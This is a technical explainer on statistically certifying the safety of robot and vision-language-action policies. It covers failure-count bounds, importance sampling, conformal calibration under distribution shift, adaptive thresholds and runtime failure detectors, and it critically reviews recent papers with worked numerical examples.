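A tester who only wants to know how often a finished robot fails can skip the scores and count failures. If a fixed policy completes n independent episodes without one, its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n. For 300 episodes, this is about 1%. The table compares the two requirements, assuming three minutes per episode, including the time to reset the scene:

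| Limit per episode | Minimum for a conformal threshold | Episodes without a failure for 95% confidence | Robot time for the direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 1,500 hours |

Most robot studies test far less than this. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical number of real trials at 20 to 40. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, a robot that completes 20 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 13.9%. After 50 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

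Each failure makes the required test longer. For a 1% limit, one failure raises the requirement from 299 episodes to 473, and two raise it to 628. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same exact binomial calculation to simulated robots, notes that the number of episodes needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. A policy that meets the limit can also fail a short test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure. The tester has to fix the number of episodes and allowed failures beforehand, because adding episodes after each failure until the result looks acceptable gives the policy extra chances to pass.

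Direct testing is enough when the system is finished and the claim concerns its overall failure rate. The tester can treat the policy, shield and fallback as one unit, so the failure count includes errors that separate calibrations may miss, such as a late braking command. Conformal calibration instead sets the margin or threshold that the shield applies while the robot is running. A developer may need both, with one group of episodes to set the threshold and a fresh group to test the result. Reusing the calibration episodes for the test would make the robot look safer than it is, because the developer chose the threshold to fit those episodes.

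Both methods need the episodes to be representative, and the direct test also needs them to be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated if they share a setup or an operator, or if the robot runs continuously. Suppose a tester runs 30 episodes on each of ten days, and failures depend entirely on how someone mounted the camera that morning. The 300 episodes then count as only ten independent trials, and even if none of them fails, the test can only show that the failure rate is at most 26%.

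### Searching for rare failures

Random testing becomes less informative as a policy improves, because most episodes are uneventful. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) address this "curse of rarity" in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* by training a model to predict which situations will lead to failure, then collecting more data from them. They describe the model's output as a ranking rather than a calibrated probability. The ranking can guide a search for failures, but a tester still needs a way to convert the results into a failure rate.

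Importance sampling does this by testing risky situations more often and giving each result less weight. Suppose 1% of a robot's starting positions are risky and half of those lead to a failure, so the true failure rate is 0.5%. A tester expects five failures in 1,000 ordinary tests. If the tester instead draws half of the 1,000 tests from the risky positions and half from ordinary operation, about 505 tests start in a risky position and about 252 fail. Risky positions come up 50.5 times as often as in ordinary operation, so each failure counts as 1/50.5 of a failure, and the estimate is again 0.5%. The tester includes the ordinary half in case the robot also fails in positions the tester thought were safe.

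*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) derives an upper bound on the failure rate from such weighted results and tests it on a simulated car following another. A simplified calculation, which assumed the car could brake at 8 m/s², had produced a set of supposedly safe starting distances and speeds. With more realistic braking of 3 m/s², about 0.85% of those starting conditions led to a crash, all near the edge of the set. Targeted sampling reached a tight bound on this rate with fewer tests than ordinary sampling.

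Targeted sampling helped much less on a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables. After a million flights, the bound was 1.38% with targeted sampling and 1.43% with ordinary sampling, while the true failure rate was about 1.37%. The model that Dietrich and colleagues trained to find the dangerous region missed some of the failures.

Their bound is also poorly suited to tests on a real robot. It includes an allowance for large weights. At 95% confidence, this allowance is at least about 8.6/N for N tests, nearly three times the bound from N ordinary tests without a failure. In the example with the risky starting positions, 1,000 targeted tests would give a bound of about 2.3%, while 1,000 ordinary tests with five failures give 1.05%. After 100,000 tests, which only a simulator can run, targeted sampling gives a slightly lower bound, 0.52% compared with 0.54%.

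To calculate the weights, the tester must also know how often each situation occurs in ordinary use. This is easy when the randomness comes from a generative AI model's choices, because a computer can read out the model's probabilities, but nobody can do the same for physical events such as a child reaching across a kitchen counter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied the easier case. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, its method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in the tests that were easiest to verify.

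DNV, an assurance company with a co-author on the work by Dietrich and colleagues, acknowledges in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the bound depends on a sufficiently realistic simulator and the right description of normal operation. The company still considers such conditional evidence valuable because others can examine and challenge the assumptions. That is a fair defense, but an error in either assumption can easily change the result by more than the gap between 1.38% and 1.43%.

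### Can simulated cases count?

Adding simulated episodes to a real calibration set invalidates the guarantee unless they match real ones. Two methods use simulated cases but keep a guarantee based on the real ones.

For direct testing, Badithela and colleagues pair each real trial with a simulated copy of the same object and starting position. They then run many more simulations and correct the result:

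estimated real performance = average over simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

If the robot scores 80% in simulation and its real score averages five points lower in the paired trials, its estimated real score is 75%. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the simulation score and the average gap, so it remains valid even if the simulator is poor.

One experiment used 60 paired trials of a robot arm picking up toy kitchen items. For a policy trained on a single task, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Getting the same improvement from real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort, by the study's measure of hardware trials saved. For π₀, a vision-language-action model, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was about 20%. Leaving out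 one of the starting positions eliminated both the correlation and the benefit.

More simulation cannot remove the remaining uncertainty, because the correction depends on the 60 real trials. In one check, the interval stopped shrinking within 5,000 simulations. This is especially a problem for rare violations, because 60 real trials without a violation are too few to tell whether the simulator's rate of 1 in 1,000 should be 1 in 100. Even if the 25% saving carried over from average task scores to rare failures, certifying a limit of 1 in 1,000 would still take more than 2,000 real episodes.

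*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to set a conformal threshold using a small real calibration set and a large synthetic one. The method computes the threshold from the synthetic scores but keeps it between two of the real scores. If there are 15 real cases and the lower limit is the 13th smallest real score, coverage is at least 13/16, or 81%, however bad the synthetic data are. If the synthetic scores closely resemble the real ones, coverage is close to the intended 95%.

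With only 15 real cases, an ordinary 95% prediction set would have to include every possibility, so adding simulated cases is a real gain. But the guaranteed minimum still depends on the real cases, and for any useful threshold, 15 of them can guarantee at most 15/16, or about 94%. Bashari and colleagues tested the method on image classification and tabular data, not on robots. A certifier who trusts the simulator could accept the higher figure, while one who does not would have to use the guaranteed minimum.

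### Who decides what counts as a violation?

Every calibration case needs a label, and labels can be wrong. A force sensor can label a hard contact automatically, but a person has to judge many other outcomes. Badithela and colleagues scored real trials on a five-level scale, with 0.25 for an object that slipped from the gripper and 0.5 for a successful grasp. It matters little if two observers disagree about a slip when the scores measure skill, but a missed violation makes the bound in a safety claim too low. If observers overlook one violation in five, a 1% limit on recorded violations allows a true rate of 1.25%.

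Hazards are harder to label than violations because the label depends on what would have happened next. To find out whether an action made a collision unavoidable, a tester has to run the backup maneuver from that exact moment. The tester can restore that moment and try again in a simulator, but gets only one attempt on a real robot. If the policy avoids the collision on that attempt, the tester still doesn't know whether the backup would have worked.

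The most useful calibration data comes from unsafe episodes, but testers should not deliberately put people in danger to collect it. A 1% limit on missed alarms requires at least 99 such episodes. Testers can collect collisions acceptably by using a crash-test dummy, a foam obstacle or a slower arm, but a dummy doesn't flinch or step back as a person might. They can also count near misses, such as any approach within ten centimeters. The certificate then covers near misses rather than injuries, which is a stricter claim if every injury involves such an approach.

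Some developers avoid collecting failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets the alarm threshold of a two-armed robot using only normal runs, taking the maximum score from each. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* also calibrates only on successful runs. This is safe and cheap, but the resulting guarantee covers only false alarms. With 99 successful runs and α = 5%, a new successful run triggers a false alarm with a probability of at most 5%. The bound doesn't limit how many failures go unnoticed, and the tester still needs failed runs to estimate that.

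### A separate calibration set for each task or group

A single threshold for all tasks can hide a dangerous task. Suppose a robot performs ten tasks 30 times each and has three failures, all while handling knives. Its overall failure rate is 1%, but its failure rate with knives is 10%, and 30 trials are too few to rule out a rate as high as 24%. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a study of robot policies with memory, pools results across tasks in this way and notes that this treats outcomes from different tasks as exchangeable. Pooling is reasonable for summarizing average skill on a fixed list of tasks, but a low average failure rate does not make the knife task safe for people nearby.

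The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, which statisticians call Mondrian calibration. Situations can be grouped by task, place, kind of person or outcome. For example, a bound on missed alarms groups situations by whether they turned out safe or unsafe, and calibrates only on the unsafe ones.

The amount of data needed grows with the number of groups. With 300 calibration episodes, the lowest error rate a conformal threshold can support is 1/301, or 0.33%. If those episodes are split evenly across ten tasks, the lowest rate for each task is 1/31, or 3.2%. If the tester also separates three kinds of lighting and two kinds of floor, there are 60 groups, which together need at least 1,140 episodes for a 5% limit in each group and 5,940 for a 1% limit.

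Bashari and colleagues designed their method partly for this shortage. The large second dataset can be synthetic or come from related groups. A tester with only 15 recordings of people in wheelchairs could use thousands of recordings of other pedestrians as the second dataset. If the robot predicts both groups equally well, the extra data improves the wheelchair threshold. If it doesn't, the 15 wheelchair recordings still guarantee a minimum level of coverage, though a lower one than other pedestrians get.

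Calibration by group covers only groups that are in the data. For a claim about a new place, each place in the data counts as one case. If a tester records 200 episodes in each of five kitchens, all 1,000 episodes count toward a claim about those five kitchens, but a claim about a sixth kitchen, drawn from the same kind of homes, has only five independent cases behind it. The lowest error rate that five cases can support is 1/6, or about 17%.

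## What happens to the guarantee when the robot or its surroundings change?

A conformal threshold is valid only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, and this condition can fail in two ways. Policy-induced shift occurs when the robot acts differently and so meets different situations. Deployment shift occurs when the world or the sensors change, for example when rain lands on the camera lens.

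Suppose a taxiing aircraft misjudges its position in 2% of camera images near the centerline and in 20% of images near the edge. During calibration it spent 90% of its time near the centerline, so its overall error rate was 3.8%. An engineer then adds a shield that makes the aircraft hesitate near the edge, and it now spends 30% of its time there. The overall error rate nearly doubles, to 7.4%, although the camera works as before. Deployment shift would instead be a change such as rain raising the error rate near the centerline from 2% to 6%.

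### How a safety margin can cause a crash

Adding a shield makes calibration circular. The tester calibrates the shield's margin on runs without the shield or with an older margin. The new margin changes how the robot acts, which changes the errors the margin has to cover. Recalibrating on new runs with the shield on gives a different margin, which changes the robot's behavior again.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which this makes a safe system unsafe. One can picture it as a cart that starts up to 1 m to the right of a wall at x = 0. In the model, the cart's velocity equals the command u, and positive commands move it right. In reality, the motor runs backward and the velocity is −(1 + x)u.

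The calibration policy always sends u = −0.3. The model predicts that the cart will roll into the wall, but it rolls away, so every run is safe. The tester records the largest gap between predicted and true speed in each two-second run. In 90% of runs this gap is at most 1.34 m/s, which becomes the margin for a control barrier function. The filter now requires

u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34.

The old command of −0.3 fails this test, so the filter replaces it with a command of at least 0.84. That would move the cart safely away from the wall if the model were right, but with the motor reversed, every cart hits the wall in less than a second. The gap between predicted and true speed is at least 2.5 m/s in every run, far above the margin. Most engineers would notice a reversed motor, but the example shows that the filter can cause a crash even when the conformal calculation is correct.

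### Counting errors separately for each true state

Scarbro and Mangal's 2026 shield avoids the circularity by using error rates that don't depend on where the robot goes. For each true state, the tester counts how often the perception network gives each possible output. The 2% error rate near the centerline and the 20% rate near the edge stay separate, so how often the aircraft visits each place doesn't affect either rate.

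These rates come from a limited number of images, so the tester puts a confidence interval around each one. If the network misreads 20 of 1,000 images of a state, the exact 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. The guarantee requires all the intervals to contain their true rates at once, so each has to be somewhat wider than that.

During operation, the shield keeps track of beliefs. A belief assigns a probability to every state the robot might be in, given its past actions and observations. Because the error rates are intervals, many beliefs fit the same history, and the shield has to consider all of them. Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states, in which the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

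(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield must treat it as having a 54% chance of being safe. A simpler shield that used the middle of each interval would calculate 73%.

The guarantee builds on an ordinary shield that assumes perfect perception and lists the allowed actions for each state. It has three parameters:

- β is the designer's threshold. The new shield allows an action only if, under every belief that fits the history, the action is on the true state's list with probability at least β.
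- γ is the lowest probability that an action on the list keeps the robot inside a chosen set of safe states for one more step.
- H is the number of steps.

Each step then preserves safety with probability at least βγ, and a run of H steps is safe with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ.

This holds with a chosen level of confidence over the data used to build the intervals. As with other per-step bounds, the risk adds up over a run. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, the certificate guarantees only a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of a safe run. The bound is low partly because the proof counts every action not on the list as a failure, although many such actions are harmless.

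Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield in simulation, with 200 runs per setting. They compared it with a single-belief shield, which uses one estimate for each error rate. For each shield, they reported the threshold with the fewest failures:

| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, 20 steps | Interval | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Taxiing, 20 steps | Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
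| Obstacles, 25 steps | Interval | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Obstacles, 25 steps | Single belief | 16% | 52% | 32% |

On the taxiing task, the interval shield had fewer failures and slightly more safe finishes. The obstacle results are harder to interpret. The robot moves on a grid with 50 states, but its perception gives only three different outputs, which are seldom enough to determine its position. Among the runs that did not get stuck, about 30% failed with the interval shield and 33% with the single-belief shield, so most of the interval shield's improvement seems to come from stopping more often. When the simulation used whichever error rates within the intervals caused the most failures, the interval shield failed in 27% of taxiing runs and the single-belief shield in 37.5%.

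The 25.5% failure rate occurred at β = 0.90, where the certificate guarantees only a 12% chance of a safe run. At β = 0.95, the guaranteed chance rises to 36%, but 34% of the simulated runs failed. In both cases the robot was safe much more often than guaranteed, but its failure rate was still far too high for an aircraft. The calculation was also too slow for the two larger tasks, which had 82 and 344 states.

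In a separate taxiing test, the 2025 conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The test involved neither kind of shift, so it provides little evidence about the interval shield's main advantage, that its error rates stay valid when the policy changes.

Under deployment shift, the guarantee covers any error rates that stay inside their intervals, even if they vary from step to step. If rain raises an error rate from 2% to 6% and the interval ends at 3.1%, the guarantee no longer applies. Collecting more images in dry weather narrows the interval, so an even smaller increase in the error rate would fall outside it.

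### Reweighting the old cases

If the mix of situations changes in a known way, the tester can keep the old calibration cases and count some of them more heavily. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each situation x the weight

w(x) = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x in calibration).

For a new case x, calibration case i then has the normalized weight

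pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration cases scoring at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α. The new case's weight is included by treating that case as having an infinitely high score, which serves the same purpose as the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula.

For the taxiing aircraft, images near the edge were 10% of the calibration set but are 30% of the images in use, so each gets a weight of 3. Each image near the centerline gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. Using these weights to set the shield's threshold restores the intended error rate.

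Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on measurements of the noise that aircraft wing sections make in a wind tunnel. With a 90% target, ordinary prediction intervals covered 82.2% of cases after the mix changed, and reweighted ones covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more from one random split to the next, because a few heavy cases have a large influence on the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is

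(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ))² / (w(x₁)² + … + w(xₙ)²).

For 1,000 images from the taxiing aircraft, this gives about 690.

The effective loss of data can be much larger if the tester wants confidence in one particular calibration set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) discusses a case in which a few situations have a weight of about 21 and the rest about 0.99. This would happen, for example, if a rare situation rose from 0.05% of all cases to 1.05%. By the rule of thumb, this loses only about 17% of the data. But some confidence bounds scale with the largest weight, which has the same effect as making the calibration set 21 times smaller.

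Reweighting requires the weights to be known or well estimated and the errors in any given situation to stay the same. It can therefore correct for an aircraft that spends more time near the edge, but not for a camera that works less well in rain. It also cannot give weight to a situation that never occurred during calibration. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same approach for label shift, in which the mix of outcomes changes but cases with a given outcome look the same as before.

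The weights of whole episodes can become very large. If a new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to take each action in a 100-step episode, the weight of that episode is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. With weights this large, a tester would need a very large number of old episodes to conclude anything about the new policy.

### Allowing for any change up to a set size

When nobody knows how conditions will change, a tester can still assume a limit on the size of the change. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. If this distance is at most ρ, then

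error rate in use ≤ error rate in calibration + ρ.

To keep the error rate at α, the tester calibrates at α − ρ. Suppose the calibration set contains no fog, and fog occurs in at most 3% of the episodes in use, so ρ is 3%. For a 5% limit, the tester calibrates at 2%, which requires at least 49 calibration episodes instead of 19. The bound then holds even if the robot fails in every foggy episode. If fog could occur in 10% of episodes, this method could not support a 5% limit, however much clear-weather data the tester had.

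Other methods assume a limit on how much the scores can change. If no prediction error grows by more than M, adding M to the threshold is enough to preserve the guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point to verification and control methods based on f-divergences, a family that includes total variation, and on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. They object that these methods need exact knowledge of the set of possible distributions. The guarantee depends on the assumed limit being correct, and calibration data collected before the change cannot confirm that it is.

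### Changing the policy in measured steps

Engineers can control policy-induced shift, unlike shift caused by the weather. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use this control to address the circular dependence between the margin and the robot's behavior. They update the margin in rounds, each time accounting for the effect of the update itself.

In round j, the robot runs with margin rⱼ, and the tester calculates a new conformal threshold qⱼ from those runs. Switching to a new margin r will change the robot's behavior and therefore its errors. If each unit of change in the margin can raise the largest error in a run by at most κ units, the new margin must satisfy

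r ≥ qⱼ + κ|r − rⱼ|.

For κ below 1, the smallest solution is

rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ + κrⱼ)/(1 + κ) if qⱼ < rⱼ, and (qⱼ − κrⱼ)/(1 − κ) otherwise.

Suppose the current margin is 12 cm and κ is 0.3. If new runs give a threshold of 9 cm, the next margin is 9.7 cm, and if they give 15 cm, it is 16.3 cm. In both cases, the distance added to the threshold covers the errors that the change in behavior could add.

The test used a simulated robot that moves through a maze of 17 round obstacles, with 200 calibration runs in each of 20 rounds. The margin was meant to cover the largest model error in 90% of runs. A margin calibrated only once covered it in 66.8%, one that simply followed the latest threshold in 87.2%, and the new rule in 99.8%. None of the three led to a collision in this maze, even though the first two missed the 90% target. The margin calibrated once also worked well in another test, with a pendulum.

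The difficult part is κ, whose formula uses limits on how sharply the real system responds to small changes in state and command. An engineer with an imperfect model may not know these limits. They can be estimated from data, but the guarantee then holds with less confidence. κ also grows exponentially with the length of the run, while the proof that the margins settle requires it to be below 1/3. Each update also requires a new set of runs with the current policy, and the first of these may be unsafe.

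Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy that is already safe enough and limit how far a new one may depart from it. In situation x, the safe policy takes action a with probability π_safe(a | x), and the new policy takes it with probability π_new(a | x). The method caps the ratio between them at c:

π_c(a | x) ∝ min(π_new(a | x), c × π_safe(a | x)),

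where ∝ means that the values are rescaled to add up to 1. A very small c gives back the safe policy, and a large one gives the new policy.

Suppose a delivery robot can go through a doorway slowly or quickly. The safe policy goes quickly 10% of the time and the new one 80%. With c = 2, both options get a value of 0.2, so the capped policy goes quickly half the time. To choose c, the tester reweights the safe policy's records and requires

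p₁ℓ₁ + … + pₙℓₙ + p_max B ≤ α,

where ℓᵢ is the loss in case i, pᵢ is its normalized weight under the capped policy, p_max is the largest weight the next case could have, and B is the largest possible loss. The tester starts with a very small c and increases it until the condition is about to fail.

Suppose the records contain 100 quick passages, 10 of them harmful, and 900 slow ones, 9 of them harmful. With c = 2, the left-hand side is 5.97%, so a 6% limit allows a cap of about 2. The uncapped policy would cause harm in about 8.2% of passages.

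The guarantee limits expected loss to α plus a term that grows with how much a single calibration case can change the chosen cap. It requires a starting policy whose risk is already within the limit, action probabilities that can be calculated, and a stable mix of situations. The last requirement is hard for robots to meet because their actions affect what they face next. An engineer could treat a whole episode as one action, but the ratios for its steps would then multiply, as they do in reweighting. Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on choosing training data and on designing artificial sequences that mimic biological ones, not on robots. In the sequence task, the share of the uncapped policy's proposals that violated the constraints rose above 80%, while the capped policies stayed within their limits.

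### Correcting the threshold during operation

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how conditions change. The robot checks each prediction against what happened and adjusts the error rate it uses for the next one:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the true outcome fell outside the prediction set at step t and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.05, one miss lowers αₜ from 5% to 0.25%, which makes the next set much larger. It then takes 19 correct predictions to bring αₜ back to 5%.

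Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average error rate = α + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(ηT), with the last αₜ₊₁ taken at t = T.

The value αₜ can't fall far below zero, because at zero the set contains every possibility and a miss is impossible. With the same settings, the average error rate is therefore at most 7% after 100 steps and 5.02% after 10,000, however the robot or its surroundings change. The robot has to find out the true outcome soon after each prediction, and it needs a safe action to take when the set contains every possibility.

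Correcting the margin after a miss is weak protection against irreversible harm. A robot can recover from a bad forecast about someone on the far side of the room, but a larger margin at the next step does not undo a crushed hand. Like CoCoNav's bound on unsafe time steps, the average also does not limit when the misses occur.

Setting a tiny α does not solve the problem. With α at one in a million and the same η, the robot would need about a million correct predictions to offset a single miss. At ten predictions a second, it would use the largest possible margin for about 28 hours.

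Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, criticize the standard rule for reacting in the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They replace errₜ with

Lₜ = errₜ × (1 + s × costₜ),

where the cost runs from 0 for no violation to 1 for the worst possible one, and s is a severity weight. With s = 9, the worst violation counts as ten ordinary misses. In the long run, the share of steps with a violation is at most α and the average cost per step is at most α/s, provided the robot always has a command that meets the current margin.

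In one simulated task, a car drives in a valley and is rewarded for leaving its permitted range. With α = 10%, the cost-aware rule had violations in 1.53% of steps and the standard rule in 5.98%. The average cost fell about as much as the number of violations, so the remaining violations were only slightly milder. Much of the gain seems to come from greater caution overall. The standard rule with α = 1% had violations in 0.89% of steps, with a lower average cost and slightly better task performance than the cost-aware rule at 10%.

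The cost-aware rule did recover faster in another test, where both rules let the system leave the permitted range after its behavior changed. The cost-aware rule brought the system back after one violation, while the standard rule allowed ten over the same period. Faster recovery is useful if the harm builds up gradually, as when a robot presses harder and harder on an object, but not if the first violation is a fatal collision.

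In *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation*, Hu (2026) deals with irreversibility by having a drone check a complete escape plan before it acts. The plan ends in a place that moving obstacles never enter, such as a side bay off a corridor. The exposure window is the time until the drone would get there, and the obstacle forecast only has to be right during that window.

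Shortening the window helps a lot because uncertainty grows with the square of time. An obstacle that can accelerate at 1 m/s² may be up to 2.4 m from its predicted position after 2.19 s, the full length of the forecast, but at most 1.1 m from it after 1.51 s, the average exposure window. In a corridor two to three meters wide, that difference often determines whether the drone can fly at all. The drone also adjusts its bounds on obstacle acceleration during flight, separately for slow and fast obstacles, with a rule similar to adaptive conformal inference.

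In four simulated scenes where obstacles did not give way, the drone completed 75.7% of its flights without a collision. It completed 48.4% when the forecast had to hold for the full 2.19 s, and 13.2% with fixed bounds calibrated in advance. With the same navigation policy but no shield, it completed 76.2% and had 137 collisions. With a simple shield that had no escape plan, it completed 97.2% and had ten collisions.

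The statistical target did not hold in these tests. The aim was a miss rate of 1%, but the observed rate was about 10%, because obstacles sometimes accelerated faster than the 1 m/s² that the method allows for. The theorem permits this:

average miss rate ≤ α + (1 − q₁)/(ηT) + U/T,

where q₁ is the initial acceleration bound, T is the number of updates, and U is the number of updates at which the bound hit its maximum. The drone still avoided collisions because it made a new plan at almost every step and flew only the beginning of each one. Obstacles left their predicted regions during 17% of the plans, but during only 0.093% of the parts that the drone actually flew.

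Hu describes the absence of collisions as a statistical outcome, not an unconditional guarantee. The reported percentages correspond to 576 flights, and having no collisions in that many flights rules out, with 95% confidence, a collision rate above about 0.5% in those scenes. The method also needs a refuge that obstacles never enter, and a crowded pavement may not have one.

### When the average holds and one class fails

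A repair that restores average coverage can still leave some kinds of object without adequate coverage. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested this on three families of vision-language models that match images to written labels. They calibrated prediction sets on ordinary photographs with a 90% coverage target, then used them on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same 1,000 classes of object.

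Overall coverage fell only to about 86%. But for 10% to 12% of the classes, the set contained the right label less than 70% of the time, and for the worst classes it almost never did. With about 50 drawings per class, chance alone would put almost no class below 70% if each class's true coverage were 90%. The study did not measure whether these misses led to any harm.

Results on photographs barely predicted which classes would fail on drawings. The correlation between a class's coverage on drawings and its accuracy, confidence or coverage on photographs was at most 0.19. Larger models were more accurate but had about as many classes with coverage below 70%.

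Sharma and Dutta then tried several fixes. Using a separate threshold for each class, calibrated on photographs, left the worst class with zero coverage. A method that used unlabeled drawings to realign the scores restored overall coverage to about 90%, but not the worst class, which stayed at zero. Raising the target coverage to 99.9% increased one model's worst-class coverage to 31%, with prediction sets that contained an average of 453 of the 1,000 labels.

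Only labeled drawings helped much. Calibrating each class on its own drawings raised coverage for the worst class to 75%, still below the target. With only 15 labeled drawings per class, that coverage was about 53%. With five or fewer per class, the thresholds were infinite, so the sets included every label. Without labeled drawings, the model could abstain whenever its set contained more than five options. One model that did this answered for 47% of the drawings, with 88% coverage on those. A robot that abstained as often would have to stop or ask for help more than half the time.

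## How well do these methods work on vision-language-action robots?

A VLA robot can respond to a high risk score by raising an alarm, declining to act, asking for help, or changing the action. Researchers have tested all of these responses since 2025, mostly in LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which a Franka robot arm handles household objects. Most of the studies count failed tasks rather than harm, so a good result can leave the rate of injuries unknown, as with the 96% success rate of Gemini Robotics 2.5.

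### Alarms during a run

*SAFE* (2025) describes an alarm that uses the VLA's internal features, the list of numbers the network computes from its images and instruction before it produces an action. In π₀-FAST, a version of π₀ that outputs actions as tokens, these features moved into roughly the same region whenever a run began to fail, whatever the task. A small network, trained on successful and failed runs, turns the features into a failure score and adds less than a millisecond per step.

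The simulated tests used OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST. The real-world tests used π₀-FAST on a Franka arm, with 60 runs of each of 13 tasks, and half of the runs were failures. On simulated tasks that the detector had not been trained on, the better of its two versions ranked a failed run above a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best alternative, which compares a run's features with those stored from earlier runs, reached 74%. Ranking runs by the probabilities that the VLA assigned to its own action tokens did little better than guessing.

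Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold using only successful runs. The threshold varies over the course of a run, and a new successful run of a familiar task stays below it from start to finish with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee therefore bounds the probability of a false alarm during such a run. It does not extend to new tasks, which the detector is designed for, because all the calibration runs come from familiar ones.

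*SAFE* also treats a score above the threshold as a sign of failure with confidence 1 − α, but that confidence level is not justified. Suppose α is 5%, 90% of runs succeed, and the detector catches 60% of failures. In 1,000 runs, it may raise 45 false alarms on the 900 successes and 60 correct alarms on the 100 failures, so only 57% of its alarms would be correct.

FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combines two scores. One is high when the camera image is unfamiliar, and the other when the policy's proposed actions are widely scattered. The alarm sounds only if both stay high over a short window. The policies were single-task imitation policies, not VLAs. Three tasks were simulated and two used real robots, which folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair. The choice of threshold made a large difference:

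| Threshold | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value for the whole run | Yes | 59% | 13% |
| A band that varies over the run | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| A separate value at each time step | No | 92% | 35% |

All three thresholds come from successful runs, so none of them limits missed failures. The two guaranteed versions missed 41% and 28%.

The false-alarm rates were also above their targets, which ranged from 1% to 10%. One reason is that the tests included successful runs with altered objects or positions, which the guarantee does not cover. Another is that each real task had only ten calibration runs, too few to support a limit below 1/11, or about 9%. The proof also requires separate runs for training the image score and for setting the threshold, but the experiments used the same runs for both.

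### Signals in the motor commands

An engineer can monitor a policy's commands without access to its internals. Gupta (2026) did this in *How VLAs Fail Differently* with a tool called SafeContract. The policies were VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy, which pushed a T-shaped block, and ACT, which used two arms to transfer a cube. Gupta treats them as VLA architectures, although none is built on a vision-language model. All episodes ran in simulation, 450 with SafeContract's limits and 450 without.

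The table gives the probability that each signal ranks a failed episode above a successful one:

| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals of direction | 93% | 79% | 91% |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 88% | 41% | 69% |
| Speed-limit violations | 69% | 41% | 52% |

In the table, reversals predicted failure for all three policies, while the usefulness of jerk depended on the architecture. This supports a narrower claim than Gupta's conclusion that no single monitor works for every architecture. VQ-BeT's failing runs are jerky because it selects from a fixed set of motions and jumps between them, while Diffusion Policy tends to fail smoothly, by stalling. The comparison with ACT is less clear because ACT performed a different task. The signals also cover whole episodes, so the table does not show whether an alarm would come early enough to help.

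Speed checks are common in the software that connects VLAs to robots, and Gupta calls their inability to predict failure a blind spot. But a speed limit can still prevent an injury even if it doesn't help predict whether the cube arrives, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed.

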